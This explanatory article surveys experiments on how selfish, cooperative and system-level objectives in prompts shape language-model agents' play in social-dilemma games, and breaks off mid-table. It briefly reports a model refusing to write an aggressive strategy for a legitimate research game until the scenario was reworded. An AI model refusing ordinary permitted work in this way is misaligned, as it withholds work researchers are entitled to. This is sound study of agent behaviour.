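# How selfish, cooperative and system-level objectives in prompts change the behaviour of language-model agents

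## What an objective in a prompt is and how its effect is measured

The objective in a language-model agent's prompt is the part that states what outcome the agent should pursue. That outcome may be the agent's own earnings, a fair result for everyone, or the largest total for a group. Developers write objectives for agents that bargain, trade or share a resource, and researchers vary them in experiments to measure how much the agents' behaviour changes. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory and behavioural economics, where researchers began studying selfish and generous players decades before language models existed.

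A language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. The engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. On each pass through the loop, the model reads about its situation, calls a tool or makes a move, and reads the result. In an experiment with a simple game, the model may just read the rules and the score so far and answer with one move.

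The developer steers all this mainly through the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that stays in force for the whole conversation. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, describe system prompts as directives that developers or deployers set in advance and that take precedence over what the user types. Small edits can have large effects. When the chatbot Grok adopted racist personas in July 2025, its maker xAI blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt. A deployed agent also receives other context. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) lists memory, project files and stored skills among the sources its coding agent draws on. Game experiments leave out most of this additional context, which makes the objective easier to study but the results harder to apply to a working product.

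### The parts of a prompt

Here is an invented prompt of the kind such an experiment might use:

> You manage a small farm in a valley with three others. Earn as much as you can for your own farm. Each season every farm has 1 unit of money. Each manager either keeps the unit or puts it into a shared drainage fund. The fund doubles, and the four farms divide it equally. Reply with KEEP or GIVE.

The prompt's opening sentence is the role header, which gives the agent an identity or a character. "Earn as much as you can for your own farm" is the objective. The rest is the task description, which covers the rules, available actions, payoffs and reply format. An experimenter can replace the objective with "Earn as much as you can for all four farms together" and keep every other word the same.

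Some sentences that look like objectives are policy instructions. "Give your unit every season" is one, since it names the action and leaves the agent nothing to work out. A policy instruction can even contain the word "goal". In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt that begins "Your goal is to play a tit-for-tat strategy" and then specifies which move to make after each move by the other player. An agent that obeys this prompt shows that it can follow instructions. Headers can also be hard to distinguish from objectives. For example, "You are a selfish farmer" strongly suggests an outcome without stating one.

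Real prompts are not labelled this way, and surveys of them tend not to count objectives separately. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) sorted the components of 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications and found a role in 28.4% of them and a "directive" in 86.7%. Their directive category combines goals and objectives with ordinary instructions, such as summarising a report, so the 86.7% figure is a poor guide to how often developers specify an outcome to pursue. Neumann and colleagues sorted the content of 1,309 system prompts into seven topics. One covers role and identity and another covers values and principles, but none is reserved for objectives. We can therefore only guess how common explicit objectives are in deployed agents.

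### Three objectives and their formulas

Write uᵢ for the payoff of agent i, meaning what the game actually awards it. With n agents in the group, the three kinds of objective are:

- Selfish: maximise uᵢ.
- Cooperative: maximise uᵢ + a · Σuⱼ, where the sum runs over all the other agents and a is the weight on their payoffs.
- System-level: maximise W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, the total for the group.

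When the weight a is 0, the cooperative formula reduces to the selfish one, and when a is 1, it becomes W. A negative a describes spite, a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to reduce someone else's. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used a formula of this type to explain why people in laboratory games give money away in some settings and destroy it in others. He kept the weight strictly between −1 and 1, reasoning that nobody cares more about an opponent than about himself. Taken literally, a system-level objective sets a = 1, just above the range Levine allowed for people.

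Psychologists call this weight social value orientation. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes the usual test as a task in which people allocate resources between themselves and others. Papers write the weight in different ways, which can mislead readers. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), a study of agents trained by trial and error, puts a weight α on one's own reward and 1 − α on the other's, which amounts to a = (1 − α)/α. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) uses an angle on a circle, with the agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the average reward of everyone else on the vertical axis. Angles from about 22 to 57 degrees count as prosocial. In groups of more than two, the average of the others' rewards is much smaller than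 their sum, which matters in the worked example below.

A prompt that asks an agent to "be cooperative" leaves the model to choose a, the weight on others' payoffs, and doesn't establish that the developer meant such a weight at all. People also use the word for fairness, returning favours and good manners. Charness and Rabin (2000), in *Social Preferences*, ran experiments with human subjects that separate some of these meanings. In one, player B chooses between 750 for player A and 375 for himself, or 400 each. Under a system-level objective, B would choose the unequal split because its total, 1,125, is larger. B would choose 400 each if he wanted equality, cared most about whoever ends up worst off, or was selfish, since he gets 25 more that way. About half of the participants chose the unequal split and gave up the 25.

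If an experimenter told agents to be fair and they chose 400 each, the experimenter could not tell whether the instruction had affected them. With the unequal split, B gives up 25 so that A gains 350. This is worth doing if the weight a that B puts on A's payoff is above 1/14, so even a very mild concern for others would lead B to prefer the unequal split.

Reciprocity makes a player's choice depend on what the other player did earlier. Charness and Rabin also gave B the same choice after A had turned down an outcome of 550 each. About 90% of participants then took 400 each, apparently because A had shown no willingness to be fair. To model this, Levine adds a term that makes the weight on an opponent depend on how altruistic that opponent seems, and he could not fit the bargaining data without it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026)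 uses separate parameters for the share of weight on the partner's payoff and for the gap between the two payoffs. None of these formulas includes politeness, and an agent can thank its partner warmly while taking everything.

### Four games

Most of the experiments use a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does so. Much of the research uses four games.

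In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Piche and colleagues' version, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Because the game is famous, they removed its name and relabelled the moves A and B to keep the model from repeating what it had learned about it in training.

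In the public goods game, each player chooses how much money to keep and how much to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a fixed number and split equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. This creates a dilemma when the multiplier is above 1 but below the number of players, because contributing then raises the group's total but loses the contributor money. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), for instance, uses ten agents and a multiplier of 3, so a contributor gets back 0.3 of each unit.

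In the common-pool resource game, players harvest from a shared stock, such as a forest or a fishery. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, let each player take either a modest share of the stock or twice as much. A full stock grows back completely if everyone takes the modest share, but a single round in which everyone takes double leaves nothing for the rest of the game.

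In the collective-risk game, a group must gather enough contributions to avert a disaster. Willis and colleagues use a simple version in which each player holds 1 unit. If at least half the group contributes it, every player receives 2 units, including those who gave nothing. Contributions beyond that threshold do not increase this payoff.

### A public goods game with four players

The farm prompt above describes a public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2. Suppose one manager puts in her unit. The fund doubles it to 2, and each farm receives 0.5, so she is 0.5 worse off. The other three gain 0.5 each, or 1.5 together, so the group is 1 unit richer. These figures are the same whatever the other managers do, which makes the game a clean test.

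| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Change from giving 1 unit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | uᵢ | −0.5 | Keep |
| Cooperative | uᵢ + a · Σuⱼ | −0.5 + 1.5a | Give if a is above 1/3 |
| System-level | W | +1 | Give |

Four selfish agents get 1 unit each, and four system-level agents get 2 each. A selfish agent among three givers gets the most, 2.5 units, while the givers get 1.5 each.

The 1/3 threshold depends on the group size and the multiplier. For n players and a multiplier k, an agent gives only if its weight exceeds (n − k) / (k(n − 1)). This threshold is about 0.26 with ten players and a multiplier of 3, and approaches 1/2 with a multiplier of 2 and a very large group. With a multiplier of 2, an agent with a fixed weight of 0.4 would therefore give in a group of four but not in a group of a hundred, even with the same objective in its prompt.

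Notation also matters here. A weight of 1/3 on each of three neighbours is the same as a weight of 1 on their average, which corresponds to 45 degrees on the social value orientation circle. If we read the angle as a linear weight, an agent at 40 degrees counts as prosocial but still keeps its money.

In other games, the link between objective and move is less simple. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that puts weight a on its partner's payoff should cooperate with a cooperator only if a exceeds 2/3, but with a defector as soon as a exceeds 1/4, because a defector gains more from the agent's cooperation. For weights in between, the formula has the agent defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, which is the reverse of tit-for-tat and probably not what most developers mean when they write "be cooperative".

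In the collective-risk game, the selfish and system-level objectives always lead to the same move if an agent knows how many others will contribute. It should contribute if its unit would reach the threshold, and otherwise keep the unit. The objectives can lead to different moves only when the agent is unsure what the others will do. In a group of four, a selfish agent should contribute if the chance that its unit is decisive is above 1/2, while a system-level agent needs a chance of only 1/8 because it counts the benefit to all four players. Agents that behave differently could therefore have the same goal but different guesses about the other players.

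### What else drives behaviour

When an agent with a selfish objective keeps its unit, the cause may be the instruction, the payoffs in the environment, or the model's default behaviour (what it does when the prompt states no objective).

Payoffs matter because the same objective leads to different moves under different rules. If the multiplier in the farm game rises from 2 to 5, each unit given returns 1.25 to the giver, so a selfish agent gives. Payoffs can also shape behaviour through training, with no objective in the prompt. Piche and colleagues trained several language models on social dilemmas by rewarding each agent for its own score. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model's average reward started above the level of mutual defection and fell towards it. In another of their games, rewarding each agent for the sum of both scores produced agents that cooperated steadily. Such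 training changes the model itself, whereas an agent that is only prompted reads the payoffs in the task description, and their effect depends on how the model interprets them.

Payoffs do not fully determine people's behaviour either. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) cites, as a human baseline, that people in public goods games contribute 40 to 60% of their money in early rounds and less later, although the selfish move is to contribute nothing.

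The evidence suggests that models have default tendencies, which differ from model to model. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports that models in a simulated social dilemma were either egoistic or altruistic in type, and that this split held across all the prompt variations tested. The researchers conclude that the tendency belongs to the model. That seems fair for the models and prompts they tested, though a more forceful instruction might have changed the pattern. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* suggests that its agents may have had a prosocial tendency that instructions about social value orientation could not fully override. It also suggests that consistent communication between the agents could explain the results instead, since groups of people who talk more also survive longer in that game.

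Models do not necessarily lean towards kindness by default. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used the choices of 800 agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to estimate how much weight they put on a partner's payoff. The average weight was lower than among humans, and a weight of zero or below was about twice as common among the agents as among humans, 22% of whom had one. The agents' prompts included personas, so the estimate mixes the model's own tendency with the effect of the personas.

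If an agent behaves the same with and without a selfish objective, the model may have ignored the objective, or it may already have been selfish. A difference between a selfish prompt and a cooperative one is also hard to interpret, because only one of the prompts may have changed the behaviour. A run with no stated objective provides a baseline, as long as adding an objective changes nothing else about how the model understands the situation.

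### What the usual measures can hide

The most common measure is the cooperation rate, the share of moves labelled "cooperate". It is easy to count, but using it to judge success assumes that more cooperation is always better. In the collective-risk game, the group does best when exactly as many members contribute as the threshold requires. Willis and colleagues found that strategies written under a collective instruction contributed too often in that game, and that welfare was highest when only about half the group had the instruction. In their harvesting game, the group's total is highest when everyone holds back until the final round and then takes the whole stock, so cooperating in every round also gives less than the best result.

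A measure of cooperation can also miss a lot of cooperative behaviour, depending on what it counts. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, agents can keep their money, give it to their own group's pool or give it to a pool for everybody. The main measure is the average contribution to the group pool, so an agent that gave all its money to the pool for everybody would score zero.

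A model can also seem cooperative because it is gullible. Piche and colleagues built a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players exchange messages and then divide some coins. Each holds a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. An opponent trained to maximise its own score sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, went along with this.

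Measuring group welfare as a share of the maximum avoids the problem of labels because it uses payoffs, but the worst possible outcome may not score 0. In the farm game, four selfish agents earn 4 of a possible 8 units, which is the worst possible total but scores 50%. Willis and colleagues rescale welfare so that the worst possible total is 0 and the best is 1, which gives the same agents a score of 0. Without this rescaling, greedy agents can score well above 0 in practice too. In an item-splitting game without messages, Piche and colleagues put their best agents' average of 109.8 points at about 86% of the maximum. When both sides were purely greedy, they earned 82.5 points, still about 65% of the same maximum.

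A total also doesn't show how the points are divided. Two greedy agents in Trust-and-Split averaged 27.5 points each per round, or 55 together. When an agent trained to maximise the sum of scores played a greedy one, the total rose to about 68, but the cooperator got only 17.5 of that and the greedy agent got 50.6. A developer whose customer owns the cooperating agent would want to see the individual scores as well as the total.

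One measure of bargaining is the agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, but it does not show the terms of those deals. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. A purely selfish responder should accept any offer above zero, and so should a very generous one. Both would have an agreement rate of 100%, as would a model that had simply learned to be agreeable. In the experiments that Levine reviews, people often refused stingy offers.

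Refusals can depend on the other player's earlier choices as well as on the offer. Charness and Rabin let participants choose between a split of 800 for the other player and 200 for themselves, and nothing for either. None of 36 participants chose nothing when the other player had made no earlier decision, but 6 of 58 did when the other player had passed up an even split. An agreement rate would count those six refusals as failures to cooperate, although the participants were punishing the other player's failure to cooperate. Some bargaining games have no agreements to count. In those of Piche and colleagues, a fixed rule divides the items in proportion to the two proposals, so greed shows up only in the payoffs.

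## Selfish and cooperative characters in the prisoner's dilemma

One way to make an agent selfish is to describe it as a selfish person in its prompt. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tried this on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The model is long out of date, but the experiment was large and had a control group, which some newer work lacks.

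Phelps and Russell wrote three role headers for each of five groups of characters: cooperative, competitive, altruistic, selfish and control. The cooperative group included a "diplomatic negotiator", the competitive group a "ruthless equities trader", the altruistic group a "selfless philanthropist" and the selfish group a "shrewd businessperson". The control headers were "You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant" and a blank header.

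The characters played two games. In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the division. The prisoner's dilemma lasted six rounds. Mutual cooperation paid each player $5 and mutual defection paid each $3, while a lone defector earned $7 and a lone cooperator nothing. The partner was a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat with either opening move. Phelps and Russell gave each header 30 random combinations of choice labels, letter case, pronouns and order of options, so that the results wouldn't depend on presentation. They ran the resulting 450 "participants" on three versions of GPT-3.5, for a total of 32,400 prisoner's dilemma games. In about a tenth of these games, the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer.

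| Character | Cooperative moves, prisoner's dilemma | Share of money given away, dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The characters rank in the same order in both games, though the small gap between altruistic and cooperative characters in the dictator game could be chance. Compared with the control group, the selfish headers lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 15 points and the cooperative headers raised it by only 6, so most of the difference between the two groups came from the selfish headers. In the dictator game, the cooperative headers had the larger effect.

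### Adapting to the partner

Phelps and Russell made ten predictions, of which three held, four held in part and three failed. The three that held were that cooperative characters would cooperate more than selfish and competitive ones, that cooperation would be higher in the repeated game, and that cooperative characters would respond to a tit-for-tat partner's opening move. One that failed was that selfish characters would cooperate as little as possible with every partner.

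A selfish player should depart from that prediction when its partner reciprocates. Against a tit-for-tat partner that opens by cooperating, an agent that always defects earns 7 + 5 × 3 = $22, while one that cooperates five times and defects in the last round earns 5 × 5 + 7 = $32. A selfish agent that has worked out whom it is playing should therefore cooperate in five rounds out of six with this partner, and never with a partner that makes the same move regardless. An agent that defects against everybody is acting out the word "selfish" and earns less than it could against partners like tit-for-tat.

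GPT-3.5 adapted poorly to its partners in the first version of the experiment, reported in the 2023 preprint *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics*. Selfish and competitive characters almost never cooperated with a tit-for-tat partner that opened by cooperating, which cost them money. With partners that always defected, they cooperated 29% of the time, giving up $3 each time. Perhaps the model repeated a choice that had just earned $7 but sometimes switched after one that had earned $3. A control character, the "participant in a psychology experiment", adapted best, cooperating 93% of the time with partners that always cooperated and 32% with partners that always defected.

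Most of this odd pattern disappeared in the 2025 article. On the two older versions of GPT-3.5, selfish characters cooperated less with defectors than with cooperators. On the newest version, they hardly responded to the partner. The June 2023 version was the only one whose selfish characters cooperated more with the friendly tit-for-tat partner than with the one that always cooperated, as self-interest calls for. The colour labels may have caused some of the earlier result, because "project green" was always the cooperative choice in the preprint, whereas the later experiment varied the labels. This is a guess, because the later experiment changed other things too.

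### What a "ruthless equities trader" changes

The full header for the trader adds that he "prioritizes personal gain" and enjoys outsmarting others in high-stakes deals, while the altruistic group includes a "compassionate social worker". The two headers differ in what the character wants, but also in occupation, tone, taste for risk and attitude to rivals. This makes the comparison a compound treatment, meaning that several things change at once and their effects can't be separated. Using three descriptions per group protects against a result that depends on one phrase. It doesn't help if all three share extra features, and most of the characters in the selfish and competitive groups are ruthless, cunning people in business and politics.

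The groups also mix different objectives. In the competitive group, the trader mainly wants personal gain, which is a selfish objective, while the athlete wants to win at any cost, which suggests a negative weight on the partner's payoff. One cooperative header describes someone who seeks the best outcome for all parties, which is close to a system-level objective. The altruistic environmentalist would make sacrifices for the planet, but that is no obvious reason to send money to an investment partner.

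Another complication is that the game is described as a choice between investments, which are more familiar to a trader than to a social worker. In a small extra study, Phelps and Russell found that replacing "investment" with "donation" had modest effects.

Every character's prompt also contained a selfish objective. The prisoner's dilemma prompt included the sentence "the object is to earn as much money as possible", and in the dictator game even the philanthropist was instructed to earn money for itself. Phelps and Russell kept these sentences so that only the header would vary. The prompt also included an instruction to stay consistent with the role. The experiment therefore measured how far a header can shift an agent's behaviour away from a selfish objective in the same prompt. In the dictator game, the altruistic characters gave away 44% of the money, which suggests that the shift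 can be quite large.

### A single line of character

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used a shorter header that avoids most of the extraneous detail. They gave each agent one line, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." They took these personas and the rest of the prompt from *FAIRGAME* by Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), a software framework for running games between language-model agents.

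The prompt tells a story about a criminal interrogation. It states the outcomes as penalties, calls the two moves Option A and Option B, announces that there will be ten rounds, and instructs the agent to minimise its own total penalty. At the basic scale the agent's penalties are:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 6 | 0 |
| Agent chooses B | 10 | 2 |

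Option A always gives the agent a lower penalty than option B, by 4 if the partner chooses A and by 2 if the partner chooses B. But if both agents choose B, each gets a penalty of 2, compared with 6 if both choose A, so B is the cooperative move.

Han and colleagues ran this game on five commercial models, each playing against itself: Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B-A22B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000, and used prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The two players' persona lines can combine in four ways. They ran every setup ten times, for a total of 10,000 games (5 models × 10 factors × 5 languages × 4 persona combinations × 10 repeats). Neither agent knew its partner's persona.

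Several of these models are low-cost members of their families, and they answered with very little text. One model produced about 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for 40,000 decisions, or about two per decision, which is too few to work through the penalties in writing. The results may not carry over to agents that reason at length before they move.

### Why the scale should not matter

Multiplying every penalty by the same positive number doesn't change the agents' incentives. At a factor of 1,000, Option A reduces the agent's penalty by 4,000 or 2,000 instead of 4 or 2. It is still the better move for a selfish agent, and both agents still do better if both choose B. Game theory therefore predicts that the change will have no effect on behaviour. Such an exact prediction is unusual and useful, because most changes to a prompt could reasonably affect an agent a little, which leaves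 researchers with no fixed point to compare the result with.

The prediction also applies to an agent that cares about its partner. Suppose the agent gives its partner's penalty a weight a, as in the cooperative formula. In a single round, it should choose B if a is above 1/4 when its partner cooperates, or above 2/3 when its partner defects. Multiplying the penalties doesn't change these thresholds, because it multiplies both sides of each comparison. If the line "You are cooperative." only raised a, it should make the same difference at every scale.

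As Han and colleagues explain, this depends on two assumptions: the agent cares only about the stated penalties, and the way the numbers are written makes no difference to it. The first could easily be false, since the agent may also respond to the story and the persona line, which don't scale with the penalties. An agent that cares about loyalty to its accomplice, for example, could sensibly violate the prediction. Suppose it values loyalty as much as avoiding 1 unit of penalty, and its partner cooperates. At the basic scale, betrayal saves it 2 units, so it betrays. When the penalties are multiplied by 0.1, betrayal saves only 0.2 units, so it stays loyal.

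### The reversal at small payoffs

All five models changed their behaviour with the scale. Grok changed most, from 27% cooperation at a factor of 0.01 to 91% at a factor of 2. Claude changed least, staying between 37% and 45%. Even this variation is unlikely to be due to chance, because when Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among Claude's games, they got a range that large only about once in 400 tries.

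The persona lines had stranger effects. Each pair in the table below gives the percentage of cooperative moves under "You are cooperative." and then under "You are selfish." Half of the agents got each line, so these rates follow from the averages and persona gaps that Han and colleagues report.

| Model | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 0.25 | × 1 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 / 51 | 26 / 50 | 47 / 27 | 54 / 36 | 51 / 30 |
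| GPT-5.4 Nano | 35 / 52 | 49 / 59 | 65 / 64 | 55 / 60 | 70 / 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 62 / 96 | 41 / 98 | 93 / 81 | 89 / 65 | 80 / 57 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 3 / 93 | 3 / 96 | 5 / 86 | 7 / 77 | 13 / 69 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5 / 50 | 23 / 65 | 68 / 95 | 65 / 97 | 75 / 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92 / 37 | 95 / 35 | 94 / 30 | 98 / 29 | 92 / 23 |

At scaling factors of 0.01 and 0.1, where no number in the penalty table exceeds 1, all five main models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Claude and Gemini 3.5 showed the expected opposite effect at factors of 0.25 and above. GPT's gap nearly disappeared at those larger factors, averaging 2 points. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when called selfish at all ten scales.

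The last row shows a sixth model, which Han and colleagues left out of their main results because its provider had marked it as a preview. They say the model's results did not influence this decision. The model followed the persona lines in the expected direction at every scale, so even models from the same company do not all show the reversal.

Qwen played almost opposite strategies depending on a single adjective in the prompt, but averaging over the two personas hides nearly all of this difference. Its overall cooperation rate stayed between 40% and 49% at every scale, which makes it look like a steady and rather undecided player.

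### Possible explanations

The prompt instructs every agent to minimise its own penalty, which is consistent with "You are selfish." but conflicts with "You are cooperative." If agents followed only that instruction, the selfish and cooperative ones would behave alike. The conflict might therefore explain why the cooperative line would have little effect, but not why it has the opposite effect.

Selfish agents have a reason to cooperate in a repeated game. At the basic scale, each agent loses 20 units over ten rounds of mutual cooperation, compared with 60 over ten rounds of mutual defection. But defecting in the last round always reduces an agent's own loss, so a clever selfish agent should cooperate at most 90% of the time. Selfish agents cooperated 98% of the time with Grok at the largest scale and with Gemini 3.5 at a factor of 0.1. Long-sighted selfishness doesn't fully explain these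 rates, or why Qwen's cooperative agents almost never cooperated.

Han and colleagues had no condition without a persona, so their results don't show how much each of the two lines changed Qwen's behaviour. Its default rate might be close to either of the two rates they measured or somewhere in between.

One explanation Han and colleagues offer is that the story and persona have more influence when the numbers are small. This fits Qwen, whose gap grew from 57 points at the largest scale to about 90 at the smallest. It cannot by itself explain the results for Claude and Gemini 3.5, because a persona line that encouraged cooperation at a factor of 1 should then have encouraged it even more at 0.1, but in these models the line discouraged cooperation at 0.1.

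The numbers themselves might be the problem, since payoffs below 1 are rare in text about rewards and models split them into different tokens. Han and colleagues tested one version of this idea on Gemini 3.5 by writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two. This changed cooperation by about 1 point, whereas changing the penalties' scaling factor from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 10. They measured only average cooperation, so the test doesn't directly address the persona gap. Decimals in general can't be the cause, because at a factor of 0.25 the penalties are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and Claude and Gemini 3.5 already responded to the persona in the expected direction. Han and colleagues tested no factor between 0.1 and 0.25, so it is also uncertain whether the number 1 matters.

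Differences in training after the initial phase seem likely to be part of the reason Qwen and Grok reverse the persona everywhere and the other models don't, but this doesn't identify what the training changed. Han and colleagues also consider whether the models learned from human writing to treat large stakes differently. In experiments with people, higher stakes usually have a modest effect, in a consistent direction for a given game. The effects on the models were often much larger and differed in direction from model to model.

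### Cooperating with whom?

Han and colleagues think the most likely explanation for Qwen's and Grok's behaviour is that the story is ambiguous. A suspect in an interrogation can cooperate with an accomplice by keeping quiet or with the police by talking. A model that takes "You are cooperative." to mean cooperating with the police would choose Option A, which the researchers count as defection. They make no firm claim about this, and it would not explain why Claude and Gemini 3.5 change their choices as the penalties grow.

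Another possibility is that some models treat the penalties as rewards. If higher numbers in the penalty table were better, option B would give the agent more whatever the partner did: 10 instead of 6 if the partner chose A, and 2 instead of 0 if the partner chose B. Yet both agents would do better if both chose A, with 6 each instead of 2. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but A would be cooperation and B would be defection. A selfish agent that made this mistake would choose B in every round, including the last, and the researchers would record perfect cooperation. A cooperative agent that made it would choose A, which they would record as defection. Qwen's behaviour at small scales was very close to this.

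People can also confuse the two readings. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test with three payoff scales by many of the same researchers. It treats 10 as the best payoff in this matrix but labels Option A as defection, which is correct only if the numbers are penalties. In the 2026 experiment, Han and colleagues checked that the recorded penalties matched the moves, but they note that this doesn't show whether the models understood the dilemma.

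In the Arabic and Chinese prompts, the outcomes are described as penalties, but the agent is then told to maximise its reward. An agent that follows the Chinese goal sentence literally might try to collect as large a penalty as possible. Buscemi and colleagues machine-translated their templates and had native speakers edit them, but the mismatch remained. Han and colleagues noticed it and kept it to match the published prompts exactly, so they warn against attributing differences between the language versions to language itself.

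The mismatch can't explain the whole reversal in Qwen, Gemini 3.5 or Grok. It occurs in two of the five languages. If the persona effect were completely reversed in those two, with a gap of 100 points, and absent in the other three, the average gap would be 40 points. At the two smallest scales, the average reversed gap was 91 points for Qwen, 46 for Gemini 3.5 and 44 for Grok, so at least one of the English, French and Vietnamese prompts must also have produced a reversal in each of these models. The two faulty templates could in principle account for the whole reversal in Claude (22 points) and GPT (14 points). However, the goal sentence is the same at every scale, so it would have to interact with the size of the numbers to produce Claude's change of direction.

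Han and colleagues have published the records of every game, so anyone can calculate the persona gap for each language and check the selfish agents' last-round moves without running a model. Distinguishing between the two main explanations for the reversal would require new games. If models were misreading the numbers, restating the penalties as rewards would remove the reversal. If they were cooperating with the police instead of the other player, replacing the interrogation with a story that has no police would remove it.

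A third option is to spell out what "cooperative" means. Phelps and Russell's diplomatic negotiator looks for "mutually beneficial solutions", which leaves little doubt about who should benefit, and their cooperative characters cooperated more than their selfish ones. Their game also used dollar gains and a different story, so the longer headers may not be the reason. The header "You are cooperative." changes only one word of the prompt but leaves unclear whom the model should cooperate with. A fuller description settles that question but also adds an occupation, a tone and a set of habits.

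## Strategies written under selfish and collective instructions

An agent that chooses one move at a time has to read the rules and the record of past moves correctly before its objective can have the intended effect. Such misreadings may have caused the reversed results in the interrogation game. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, avoided part of this problem by asking models for a complete strategy. The model first describes in words how it would play with an instructed attitude, such as "aggressive" or "cooperative". A model then turns this description into a short computer program in response to a second request, and the program plays the game.

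Willis and colleagues used the same method in 2026 for games with larger groups. One program that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for the public goods game when its instructions used the word "altruistic" contributes in the first round. After that, it always contributes if at least half of the others have just done so, and contributes with a probability of 70%, 40% or 25% as their share falls. A program written under the word "individualistic" contributes nothing in the first two rounds or the last one. In between, it sometimes contributes, but only if at least two others have just done so. A group made up entirely of copies of this program therefore never contributes, because no copy contributes first.

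With this method, the model does not have to interpret a list of moves, which some models do so poorly that they fail to notice when an opponent is copying them. Developers can also read and test a program before they use it. One program can play any number of games, which makes experiments with hundreds of agents practical. Asking for the description first also helps to separate the choice of strategy from coding skill, though not completely, because in the 2026 study Willis and colleagues kept programs with faulty logic as long as they ran.

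A strategy written as a program can respond to other players only in the ways its code provides for, so it can't rethink its approach during play. In these experiments, it can't send messages either. The results therefore show how a model plans when asked for a plan, which may differ from how it behaves turn by turn.

### The prompt's format and the winning attitude

The 2025 study had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long superseded, write strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each combination of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and three prompt formats. The Default format explained the game and asked for a strategy. In the Refine format, the model also criticised and rewrote its first attempt. In the Prose format, the model planned for a real-world situation with the same structure as the game, such as a trade negotiation,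 then adapted its plan to the game.

Willis and colleagues simulated populations of 12 players to find out which attitude would spread. Every player played every other player. The simulation then copied one player, with high scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. This repeated until all 12 had the same attitude. An attitude with no advantage should take over in proportion to its starting share, so if eight of the 12 players start out aggressive, aggression should take over in about two-thirds of the runs.

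The table shows the results for GPT-4o from that starting point, with two cooperative and two neutral players making up the rest. Each score is the sum of a player's average points per round against its 11 opponents, calculated from the average payoffs that Willis and colleagues report.

| Prompt format | Aggressive player's score | Cooperative player's score | Runs won by aggressive players |
|---|---|---|---|
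| Default | 21.4 | 21.4 | 66% |
| Refine | 25.8 | 29.2 | 49% |
| Prose | 20.8 | 25.2 | 35% |

Against aggressive opponents, aggressive strategies earned 1.81 points a round under Default, while cooperative ones earned 1.55. In a mostly aggressive population, this advantage made up for the points aggressive strategies lost against other opponents. Under Prose, aggressive strategies earned 1.65 against aggressive opponents and cooperative ones earned 2.08, so aggressive strategies no longer had an advantage against any opponent.

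When the population started with four players of each attitude, cooperative players won most often under Default (53%) and neutral players won most often under Prose (49%). Luck could easily explain this change, because GPT-4o's cooperative and neutral strategies both tended to resemble tit-for-tat and earned nearly the same against every kind of opponent.

The Prose format makes three changes at once: it changes the story, avoids the language of game theory and adds a conversion step. The story affected whether a model would do the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics who could hide findings from a colleague. Willis and colleagues stopped the refusals by moving the scenario to commercial engineering.

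Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The format still mattered, but in a different direction. From the mostly aggressive start, aggressive players won this share of runs:

| Model | Default | Prose | Refine |
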